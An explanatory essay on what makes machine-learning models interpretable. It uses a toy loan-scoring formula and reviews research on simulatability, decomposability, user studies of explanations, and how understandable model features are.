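# What makes a machine-learning model understandable: its covariates, how they are combined, how many there are, and who is asking

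## What is being asked when a model is called interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its output. A model is a rule, usually fitted by a computer to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will have a heart attack. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, while others contain millions or billions of fitted numbers, and nobody learns much by reading them. Banks, hospitals and courts use predictions from models to make decisions, and the people responsible for those decisions or affected by them often want to know what they were based on.

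Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human", and concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* offers two definitions: the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The second does not require the first, since a clerk who has watched a thousand loan decisions may correctly predict the next refusal without knowing what causes it.

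Later work has not settled what makes a model interpretable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, complain that the usual test for whether people can explain a whole model is still "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats as an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable for a given person or group. Usage also varies. The textbook chapter treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "interpretable" for the simplicity of a model and the meaning of its parts, and "explainable" for the model's scientific content.

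Many systems don't need to be interpreted. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where either errors do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that interpretation is needed when the people who set the problem could not write down everything they cared about. A lender can count defaults and tune a model to predict them, but it cannot so easily write a formula for fairness, so someone has to look at how the model reaches its results and judge whether it is fair.

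### A loan model and its parts

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant on three facts:

risk score = −2 + 0.7 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income − 0.1 × years in the job

A higher score means that default is more likely. The score is in log-odds, which a further step converts to a probability. An applicant with 2 missed payments, debts at 40% of income and 5 years in the job scores −2 + 1.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1.

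Each of the three facts is a covariate, an input variable of the model, often called a "feature". The number that multiplies a covariate is its weight, or coefficient. The aggregation is the set of operations that turn the covariates into one result, the output. Here, it multiplies each covariate by its weight and adds the products to −2. The recipient is whoever has to understand all this, perhaps the loan officer, the applicant or an auditor.

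Formulas like the one in this toy example are used in practice. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, the standard method for fitting such formulas, and cites interpretability as a reason. *Are logistic models really interpretable* treats logistic regression as a prototypical interpretable model, as does most of the field.

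### Models that people can read, and explanations made afterwards

The loan formula needs no separate explanation, because anyone who has it can see exactly how the score is calculated. Suppose the lender replaces it with a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and has a hundred thousand weights. Printing the weights would not explain the score to anyone. The lender could instead produce an explanation afterwards: a sentence of reasons, a few past applicants whom the network treats as similar, or a short formula that imitates the network for applicants close to the one in question.

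Lipton divides work on interpretability into transparency, which covers attempts to answer "how does the model work?", and post hoc explanation, which covers attempts to answer "what else can the model tell me?" He admits that the border is not absolute, since some post hoc techniques reveal what particular weights are for.

Explaining a decision afterwards lets the lender keep whatever accuracy the network has. It is also the only kind of explanation that people give of their own decisions. Nobody can inspect how a loan officer made up her mind, and Lipton remarks that people may decide by one process and explain by another. But an explanation that is separate from the decision can be plausible and false. The later published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may produce misleading ones, and compares this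 to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised discrimination. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further, arguing that explaining unreadable models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that developers should build readable ones instead.

Explanations made afterwards also tend to leave things out. Many rank the covariates by importance, and Merry and colleagues object that such a ranking shows which covariates the model used but not how it used them. "Missed payments mattered most" is true of the loan formula for the applicant above, but it would be equally true of many other formulas, some of which would give the next applicant a quite different result.

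Both approaches raise similar problems of understanding, though. A short formula that imitates a network has covariates, a way of combining them and a length, just as the loan formula does, and a person can fail to follow it for the same reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want tests of explanation quality that work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or something added later. An imitation must also be accurate about the model it stands for, and it can fail at this even if it is perfectly clear. Merry and colleagues define a model as explainable if there is a representation of it that is accurate, is in a language the audience understands, and meets the purpose of the explanation.

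### Taking in the whole and understanding the parts

Within transparency, Lipton separates two notions that people often run together.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent if a person can consider all of it at once. His test is whether a person given the inputs and the fitted numbers can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The loan formula passes easily because it takes only three multiplications and a short sum. Some researchers aim for this property from the start. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), for instance, presents a method for building weighted checklists that people can apply in their heads.

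A model's size and the time needed to calculate a prediction are separate matters. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. If each question has two answers and the tree branches evenly, a tree with 1,024 endpoints requires only ten questions for each applicant. A loan officer could work out a single case in a minute and still not understand the tree as a whole. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

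He also grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, and argues that human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude separate a formula with 3 covariates from one with 3,000, so the notion by itself settles only extreme cases. It does show that no family of models is interpretable just because of its type. A linear model with enough covariates, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

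Decomposability requires every input, fitted number and step of the calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. In the loan model, the weight 0.7 is the amount one more missed payment adds to the score if the other two covariates stay the same, and 0.03 is the amount one more percentage point of debt adds. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered covariates are not decomposable because their inputs lack such an explanation.

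Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Similarly, if the lender added the applicant's age to the loan model and refitted it, the weight on years in the job might shrink or even change sign, because older applicants have had more time to stay in one job. "Each year in the job lowers the score by 0.1" therefore describes the formula correctly but is weak evidence about how job tenure affects anyone's finances.

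(Lipton has a further notion, algorithmic transparency, which is about the training procedure: whether it will settle on a unique solution, for example. That matters more to the people who build a model than to those who have to read it.)

### What has to suit the recipient

Doshi-Velez and Kim go into more detail about what might make one explanation easier than another. They call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, a chunk being whatever a person handles as one item in thought, and they list properties that may matter:

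- the form of the chunks, which may be raw covariates, derived ones that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases) or typical cases
- the number of chunks
- their structure, since rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time
- the way they combine, whether linearly or not, and whether more of a covariate always pushes the output in the same direction
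- uncertainty, and how well people understand measures of it

On the recipient's side, they name expertise and available time, among other things. They present all of this as hypotheses for others to test, without experiments of their own to support it.

A recipient understands an explanation only if its covariates, their aggregation and their number all suit that recipient. Treating structure and combination together as aggregation, and leaving uncertainty aside, makes this claim definite enough to check. We should not expect these necessary conditions to be sufficient. The physics paper points out that people cannot interpret a model they have no access to, however simple it is. Understanding a model also does not make it right, since, as Merry and colleagues stress, a model that is wrong about the world can have a full and valid explanation.

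The conditions are worth separating because a model can fail one while meeting another, as small changes to the loan model show.

Start with the covariates. Let A be missed payments plus years in the job, and let B be missed payments minus years in the job. Then the lender can write:

risk score = −2 + 0.3 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income

For the applicant above, A is 7 and B is −3, and the score is again 0.1. This formula gives every applicant the same score as the original. It still has three covariates and is still a plain sum, so a loan officer can compute it as fast as before. But nobody in a bank has a use for A, and its weight has no sensible interpretation. To raise A by one while B stays fixed, an applicant would have to miss half a payment more and spend half a year longer in the job. The model is therefore still simulatable but no longer decomposable. *xMICD*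 (2026), which deals with diagnosis codes in medical models, points out more generally that even linear regression is hard to interpret when its inputs lack clear meaning.

Now restore the original covariates and change only the aggregation:

risk score = −0.75 + ln(1 + missed payments × e^(debt ÷ 20)) ÷ (1 + √years)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is the constant 2.718…, and debt and years are defined as before. The same applicant again scores about 0.1. The three covariates are all familiar, and anyone with a scientific calculator can find the score, but there is no longer a short answer to what a missed payment does. With this applicant's debts and years in the job, the first missed payment adds about 0.66 and the third about 0.12, and both figures change for somebody with other debts. If an applicant has never missed a payment, debt and job tenure drop out of the formula, which few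 readers would notice unprompted. Merry and colleagues make a related point about medical risk. Someone may understand how a model treats age and how it treats blood pressure, and still need an explanation of whether it adds the two effects, multiplies them or does something else.

The third change is to the number of covariates. The lender still uses a plain sum, but now it has 300 covariates, each with an ordinary name, such as late electricity bills, late rent, number of credit cards, and months since the last house move. Each term is as easy to understand as "0.7 × missed payments", but at ten seconds a term, one score takes 50 minutes to work out by hand, and nobody can keep all the terms in mind. The model is still decomposable but no longer simulatable. Merry and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a large regression model may not be explainable, while a sparse neural network,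 one with few connections, could be.

The lender might try to fix the long formula by grouping its terms into, say, six subtotals with names such as "repayment history". That gives the reader fewer items to keep in mind at once, but it also adds covariates that somebody must define and puts a sum inside a sum. The three conditions can fail separately, but fixing one may make the others harder to meet.

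How understandable a model is depends on who is reading it. An applicant who hears the original three-term formula once, over the telephone, may take in none of it, even though it shows that cutting her debts from 40% to 30% of income would lower her score by 0.3, which she probably wants to know. An auditor with a spreadsheet and a free week may have no trouble with 300 terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such differences. A decision at a bedside has to be understood quickly, whereas a scientist may spend hours on a model, and experts in a field may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

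## How to tell whether someone has understood

An applicant who hears a lender's reasons and an auditor who has read the whole formula may both say they understand. To check whether they do, we first have to decide what understanding would mean in each case. By Merry and colleagues' definition, an explanation must be accurate about the model, use language its audience understands, and suit its purpose.

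The sentence "cutting your debts from 40% to 30% of your income would lower your risk score by 0.3" meets all three demands for an applicant who wants to know what to do before she applies again. It is just as accurate and easy to read for an auditor who wants to know whether the model puts young people at a disadvantage, but it is useless to the auditor because it leaves out job tenure, which young applicants have had less time to build up. Whether a sentence, chart or formula is a good explanation depends on who is reading it and for what purpose.

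Merry and colleagues also separate what an explanation claims from the evidence for the claim. A patient can understand that beta-blockers ease performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down without being able to read a clinical trial, and a pharmacologist can check the evidence. Similarly, an applicant can rely on an auditor to check the accuracy of what she has heard. But she has to understand it herself, and the definition includes no test of whether she does. Merry and colleagues say that their framework checks whether every part of a model has an explanation but does not assess how good or useful the explanation is, which they leave to whoever built the model.

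### Real tasks, simplified tasks and measurements without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible checks into three levels, according to how close they come to actual use.

In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use an explanation do their real work with it. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to also compare the machine's explanations with those people give one another, since a machine's explanation may be better than none but worse than a colleague's.

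Human-grounded evaluation tests people on simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can do these tasks, so the experiments cost less and can include more people.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers choose a measurable stand-in for understanding, such as the number of covariates, and show without testing people that one model does better on it than another. This is only worth doing if experiments on people have already shown that the stand-in tracks understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers often simply claimed that a class of models was interpretable and then optimised within it.

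### Five things to ask of a recipient

The most direct test of simulatability is to give people an input and ask them to predict the output, which researchers call forward simulation. A loan officer might have to score somebody with 1 missed payment, debts at 20% of income and 10 years in the job. (The answer is −1.7.)

People can predict a model's output well for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which reveals the answer. If the model is usually right, someone who knows the subject can usually match it by guessing the truth. People also learn from examples. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students who had not yet seen any explanation correctly predicted 71% of a neural network's outputs on whether people earned more than $50,000, and 63%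 of another network's outputs on whether film reviews were favourable.

Hase and Bansal measured how much more accurately students predicted a model's output after studying explanations. They compared five kinds of explanation, using 32 students and over 2,100 answers. LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a short weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points. Showing a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points. No other gain was clear. These two results are modest evidence, because chance alone would produce about one such result in the twenty comparisons they report.

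Auditors more often have to check an output than produce one. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three tasks: predicting an output, checking one, and judging whether a changed input would alter it. They invented rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Participants tended to be most accurate at checking a recommendation and were least accurate at saying whether a change in one observation would affect it. In each of six experiments, the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were roughly 30% to 80% lower for changed inputs than for prediction.

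High scores for checking are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. The questions about changed inputs also allowed only two answers, yet people did worse on them than on prediction, where they had to choose from a list.

Questions about changed inputs come in two forms. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people what they would have to change to get a desired output. If the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0, the applicant who scores 0.1 might answer that she should cut her debts to 36% of income. Hase and Bansal asked people what the network would do with an edited input, because this is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of question to test explanations of language models' outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim's question is closer to what a refused applicant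 wants to know.

In all of these tasks, a correct answer is one that agrees with the model. People may also need to notice when the model is wrong. Suppose the applicant missed her two payments while she was in hospital and has since recovered. The formula treats them like any other missed payments, and an officer can reproduce the score without wondering whether it fits her. Experiments with alien diets can't test whether people notice such errors, because participants know nothing about aliens that would give them reason to doubt a recommendation.

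Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people's understanding of models that predict house prices. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in this study simulated a model best when they could see its inner calculations. But *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reports that seeing a model with few covariates did not make people's own predictions more accurate. It may even have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes, because they had too much information. A lender that tested its officers only on predicting a model's scores could miss both problems.

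A bank or hospital usually cares ultimately about whether its staff act well, and explanations don't always help with that either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

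Good results are ambiguous too. If a model is better than the loan officers at predicting default, an officer who understands nothing and always follows it may make better loans than a thoughtful colleague who sometimes overrules it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) addresses this by asking participants to estimate both the true price of each house and the AI's estimate of it. Participants later choose whether they or the AI should make the estimate, which shows how far they trust it in practice. The study tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the prediction to differ. Compared with a control group, explanations that gave a range of values significantly improved both understanding of the model and this practical trust, while explanations that gave a single value did not.

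### The clerk with a calculator

Imagine that a lender gives a temporary clerk a calculator and this formula:

output = −2 + 0.7 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 − 0.1 × x3 + 0.4 × x4 − 0.2 × x5

A person can learn to calculate a model's output without being told what the inputs or the output stand for. She predicts every output correctly, catches every wrong total that a colleague shows her, and can say what happens if x2 falls by 10. By the standard of simulatability, she understands the model perfectly. But she doesn't know whether it scores borrowers or forecasts the barley harvest, so she won't notice if somebody enters x3 in months instead of years, and she can't advise a loan applicant who asks for help.

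How much this matters depends on the purpose. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a model's calculation of his client's risk score. The clerk could do that for him. By Merry and colleagues' definition, the unlabelled formula is an adequate explanation for someone who only has to verify arithmetic, but for hardly anyone else.

The clerk does not know what the inputs and the output mean. She may or may not have a feel for how the formula behaves, and philosophers of science have a test for that. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible, whose results depend on context and can change over time. As de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, now word it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize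 qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without performing exact calculations. Scientists who can do this have some insight into how the theory works, and can use it to build models of new phenomena. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts the criterion because it lets an experimenter find out whether scientists have understood a new idea by looking at what they can do with it.

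The clerk can pass this test with her weighted sum, because she can see without calculating that the output rises with x1, and by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, applies the criterion to machine-learning models. He considers only whether people grasp the function from inputs to outputs, and sets aside how well it represents the world. On that narrower view, the clerk understands her formula well.

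Now give her the lender's more awkward formula from the previous section, again without labels:

output = −0.75 + ln(1 + x1 × e^(x2 ÷ 20)) ÷ (1 + √x3)

She still gets every output right. But she may not see that x2 and x3 don't affect the output when x1 is 0. If she has to try numbers to discover this, then so far she has only been following instructions. As long as she has the calculator, asking her for outputs would never show whether she understands the model or is only following instructions.

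According to De Regt and colleagues, meeting the criterion is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, so someone who fails may understand the theory in another way. They intend it for quantitative theories and expect other disciplines to need other tests. Meeting it would not give the clerk everything a scientist wants, because physicists, they note, are usually not satisfied with a purely mathematical derivation and also want a physical interpretation.

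In an experiment that comes close to the clerk's situation, Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people online to work with small models whose inputs were named only by letters. For logistic regression and neural networks, the researchers led participants through each multiplication and addition, and suggested typing the last step into a search engine. For decision trees, participants followed a diagram. Participants then had to say what the model would output if one input changed, without space to redo the working. All questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. The results below are for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

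| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the original input, people did almost as well with the neural network as with logistic regression, and the small gap could be due to chance. On the changed input, their answers about the network were statistically no better than guesses, while their answers about logistic regression were about as good as before. Working through the network's steps evidently taught them little about how it behaves. However, more than a third of the participants got the original output wrong for each of these two models, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some had not understood the task.

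A clerk who sees how a formula behaves may still have no idea what its output means. Broniatowski, writing for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes knowing what an output means from knowing how it arose. He uses "explanation" more narrowly than usual, for a description of the process that produced the output, and "interpretation" for making sense of the output in light of the system's purpose and the person's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. Similarly, a model might put the chance that a patient has a bacterial illness at 5–10%. Listing the weights on fever, cough and other symptoms explains the figure, and a doctor interprets it by concluding that antibiotics would almost certainly not help and might have unpleasant side effects.

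In these terms, the clerk can explain every output but interpret none, whereas most drivers are in the opposite position. Broniatowski thinks detailed explanations of the process typically suit technical staff. That seems right for most purposes, but the lawyer who suspects a miscalculation needs to know the process even if he isn't technical.

### Feeling that one has understood

Asking people whether they understand a model is a much easier test, but they can be mistaken. Räz argues that grasping a model takes more than a sense of understanding, and that other people must be able to verify that someone has grasped it. Psychologists have good evidence for his caution. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail, and then become much less confident. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which recounts this work, also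 describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after seeing its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped with altered inputs. A composite of four kinds of explanation was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve accuracy on either the income data or the film reviews.

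People can also underrate how well they are doing. When Lage and colleagues lengthened their alien rules from 2 lines to 10, participants tended to take longer and rated the rules about 0.4 points harder to use on a five-point scale, but they did not become measurably less accurate. Their ratings seem to have reflected effort, which matters if the recipient is short of time, rather than accuracy.

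Some recent work still relies on ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of adding text written by a language model to charts that explain an AI's decisions. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI, and the higher ratings of understanding partly explained the higher trust. Ratings alone can't show whether participants understood the AI better or only felt that they did. If they only felt that they did, the text gave them no good reason to trust the AI more.

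*Conversational Explanations* (2025) asks participants to rate how well they understand the explanations of three models, and to choose the model that will be most accurate on new data. The study acknowledges that the choice is an imperfect test of understanding, because an explanation doesn't always contain the information needed to make it. Researchers also can't assume that such measures will agree. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, which found that the results of user studies were often inconsistent across trust, understanding and task performance.

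People can feel they understand a model when they don't, which is a difficulty for Merry and colleagues' account of explanation. They require a method of checking claims about the model that the intended audience accepts as adequate, and they let the limit of explainability be whatever an author can demonstrate to that audience's acceptance. This is reasonable when the audience consists of statisticians who can work through a derivation themselves. But a loan applicant who accepts a fluent paragraph has checked nothing, and the lender would learn more about her understanding by asking what would happen to her score if she paid off half her debts.

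## Covariates that mean something to the recipient

An applicant has to know what the lender counts as debt before she can say how paying off half her debts would change her score. Suppose she earns 3,000 a month, owes 14,400 in total and repays 600 a month. Her debts are 40% of her yearly income and her repayments are 20% of her monthly income, and either figure could be called "debt as a percentage of income". Her score in the loan formula differs by 0.6 depending on which figure is used.

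A covariate is understandable if the recipient recognises what it names, knows its unit and usual range, and can picture a change in it. "Years in the job" easily meets these conditions because everyone knows what a year at work is, hardly anyone stays for more than fifty, and one more year is easy to imagine. "Debt as a percentage of income" meets them once the lender has explained which debts and which income count.

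*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) turns similar requirements into a questionnaire. For a numerical covariate, people say how far they agree that they know what it measures, understand its units and can tell a high value from a low one. They also say how far they agree that it is important for the outcome, that a model should use it and that its influence is fair. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 1,440 people, each of whom rated three of nine covariates from hiring, medicine and lending. For numerical covariates, the correlation between understanding a covariate and approving of its use was only about 0.5, so people can evidently understand a covariate without thinking that a model should use it.

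### What an understandable covariate need not be

Some covariates are predictive but hard to understand. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict from medical measurements whether somebody smokes. The most important covariate in one of them was "Gtp", the level of a liver enzyme, which means little to most lay people. A loan applicant's favourite colour, by contrast, is easy to understand but presumably useless for predicting default.

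An understandable covariate need not be a cause of the outcome either. In another of the smoking models, the most important covariate was height, but nobody takes up smoking because he is tall. (Men are taller on average and in most countries smoke more, which may be part of the reason.)

The person a model judges can understand a covariate without being able to change it. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, point out that advice to become younger is no use to a loan applicant, and that asking for a smaller loan is easier than repairing a long-standing bad credit rating. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) gives the value of a currency as an example of something that changes without the applicant having any say.

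Warren and colleagues also tested whether people find categories easier to understand than numbers. They showed 127 volunteers an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The app used three numbers (units of alcohol, body weight and minutes spent drinking) and two categories (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty). Volunteers practised predicting the app's answers with feedback, and most also saw explanations. They then predicted new cases without help. They understood explanations about the categories more readily. The app used only five covariates, so some of the difference may be due to these particular ones. Still, the result gives lenders some reason to say "your credit score would have to go from bad to good" rather than "from 3.4 to 4.6".

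### A taxonomy drawn from five projects

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, searched leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention interpretable covariates and found 106. Only 30 offered any definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability by testing users. Several counted a covariate as interpretable if a human had chosen or designed it. Zytek and colleagues found this criterion inadequate in their own projects and proposed ten properties that are more specific. The loan examples here are not from their paper.

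| Property | What it requires | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It is correlated with the outcome | Missed payments |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | A number, since a weighted sum can't multiply the word "nurse" |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form that the developers intended for the model | Years in the job on a standardised scale |
| Readable | Its name uses words or codes that users know | "Years in the job", not "x3" |
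| Human-worded | Its name is the one that users would naturally choose | "Job: permanent", not "job is temporary: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Years, not the square root of years |
| Meaningful | Users can see why it would bear on the outcome | Missed payments, not the length of a surname |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into an idea that users have | "Repayment history" |
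| Trackable | Users can trace it back to the raw data | A count with a link to the payment records |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | "Payments missed in the last 24 months", not "payment trend" |

("Simulatable" applies to a single covariate here, whereas Lipton's simulatability is about a whole model.)

Which properties matter depends on the user. Developers and theorists mostly want to know what goes into the model, so they need the first three properties. People who make decisions with a model, and people affected by those decisions, are more interested in the world than in the model, so they are likely to need covariates that are readable, human-worded and understandable. Ethicists may belong to either group, depending on their training and what they are checking. The last four properties can be useful to anyone.

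The clearest case comes from child protection. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model with 461 covariates gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the covariates by hand and described them in ordinary English, yet *Sibyl* reports that most of the confusion and distrust came from the covariates, not the model or the type of explanation. Some wording was awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other covariates were clearly worded, but their effect on the score was baffling. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score considerably, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

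In other fields, users disagreed about how much developers should summarise. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted to see a patient's original pulse signal as well as its average. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to statistics about them, because they had to investigate particular web domains. But *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that learning scientists preferred a single covariate called "participation" to details such as the number of posts a student had made in a forum. Satellite engineers wanted to know which sensor readings were real, because their software had filled gaps in the data with estimates.

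Zytek and colleagues call their taxonomy partial. It is good evidence of which complaints come up in practice, but weaker evidence of how much fixing any one of them would help.

### What common transformations cost the reader

Many covariates are readable until developers prepare them for a model. The table below shows how this happens to "years in the job" for the applicant who has been in her job for 5 years. It assumes that the lender's past applicants averaged 8 years in the job, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) of 6 years.

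| Form | The applicant's value | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 years | None |
| Standardised | −0.5 | No familiar unit |
| Bins of equal width | 0–15 years | Arbitrary limits, and no exact value |
| Bins with a meaning | Past probation, under 10 years | No exact value |
| One-hot coding | On probation: 0; past probation, under 10 years: 1; 10 years or more: 0 | Three covariates to read instead of one |
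| Principal component | Component 1 = 1.2 | A mixture without a name or unit |
| Automatically generated | Missed payments ÷ (years in the job + 1) = 0.33 | A quantity that nobody uses |

Standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts all covariates on a similar scale and helps some training methods. In the loan formula, the weight of −0.1 per year becomes −0.6 per standard deviation, and the constant changes from −2 to −2.8. Every applicant keeps the same score, but nobody can turn a standardised value of −0.5 back into years without knowing the average and the standard deviation. MIT CSAIL's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of an income of $50,000, which is easier to think about than a normalised income of 0.67. The lender can easily convert the number back before showing it to anyone.

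Binning replaces a number with a range, which can help the reader if the limits correspond to something familiar. The social workers relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. Zytek and colleagues contrast "subalpine" with "2525m–3192m", an elevation range that comes from cutting the data into equal widths. But binning discards information. With the meaningful bins above, applicants with 3 and 9 years in the job look identical, while one more month can move somebody into the next bin and abruptly change their score.

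One-hot coding gives each category its own covariate, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. Developers need it, or some other numerical code, because a weighted sum can't be computed from words. But the reader can no longer picture one covariate changing by itself, because exactly one in the set must be 1, so changing one means changing another. A lender that records forty occupations has forty covariates for what an applicant sees as one fact, her job. Developers can easily fix this too, by showing "occupation: nurse" and hiding the coding.

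Principal component analysis replaces the covariates with new ones, each of which is a weighted sum of all the originals. The method chooses the first component to capture as much of the variation between applicants as possible, and each later one to capture as much as possible of what is left. For the lender, component 1 might be:

component 1 = 0.6 × missed payments + 0.6 × debt − 0.53 × years in the job

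All three covariates are standardised. If the applicant's values are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the component is about 1.2. The component is no easier to interpret than the invented covariates A and B in the rewritten loan formula. If the model is a weighted sum, the lender can multiply it out to recover a weight for each original covariate. That doesn't work for a decision tree, in which every question would be about a mixture of covariates. The MIT notes show such a tree for house prices in California. Decision trees are usually easy to follow, but a reader learns almost nothing about houses from this one.

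Software can also generate covariates by trying many combinations and keeping those that improve predictions. The example in the table is easy to misread as a yearly rate of missed payments, but the applicant may have missed the payments before she took the job. Such software may also take the logarithm of a covariate, and neural networks form their own covariates in their layers. The MIT notes compare two models of the Californian prices, one with generated covariates and one with the originals. Both account for about 85% of the variation in prices, so the generated covariates make the model harder to understand without noticeably improving its predictions.

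Pyreal, software described in the MIT notes, automatically reverses some of these steps. It merges one-hot covariates, restores original units and replaces latitude and longitude with a city name. Zytek and colleagues warn, though, that an explanation may be less faithful to the model if it uses anything other than the model's actual inputs. A city name is easier to read than coordinates, but two houses in the same city can get different predictions because of their exact locations.

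### A simple tree that nobody can read

In images, the raw covariates are unreadable from the start. MNIST is a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Someone who wants a readable model could describe each picture by five covariates: its average brightness, the brightness of its outline, the number of corners, the width and the height. A decision tree three questions deep that uses these covariates correctly identifies 33% of the digits it was trained on. A tree of equal depth that uses the brightness of individual pixels gets about 50% right, both on its training data and on new pictures. (Three yes-or-no questions lead to at most eight endpoints, so neither tree can name all ten digits.)

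The shape tree makes some sense. It classifies a digit less than 7.5 pixels wide as a 1 and uses the number of corners to separate 4s from 7s.

The pixel tree is just as simple in form. Anybody can check whether a pixel is brighter than some threshold and follow the branches to the tree's output. Brightness also has a known range, and it is easy to picture one dot getting lighter. But the reader doesn't recognise the pixel as part of anything, because it may lie on the loop of a 6 in one picture and in the blank background of the next. She can simulate the tree perfectly without knowing why those pixels distinguish a 3 from an 8.

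### Do readable covariates cost accuracy?

The results on the digits suggest that they do. A shape tree ten questions deep, with up to 1,024 endpoints, reaches only about 50% accuracy, which a pixel tree matches with eight endpoints. But five rough shape measurements are a weak test, and better ones might close the gap.

In principle, restricting developers to readable covariates can't improve the best possible model, because developers who may use any covariates can still choose readable ones. The MIT notes accept this but reply that developers have limited data and can't try everything. If they keep to covariates they know are relevant, the model is less likely to pick up chance patterns that fail on new cases. Developers rarely find the best possible model, so it takes experiments to find out whether the restriction makes their models better or worse.

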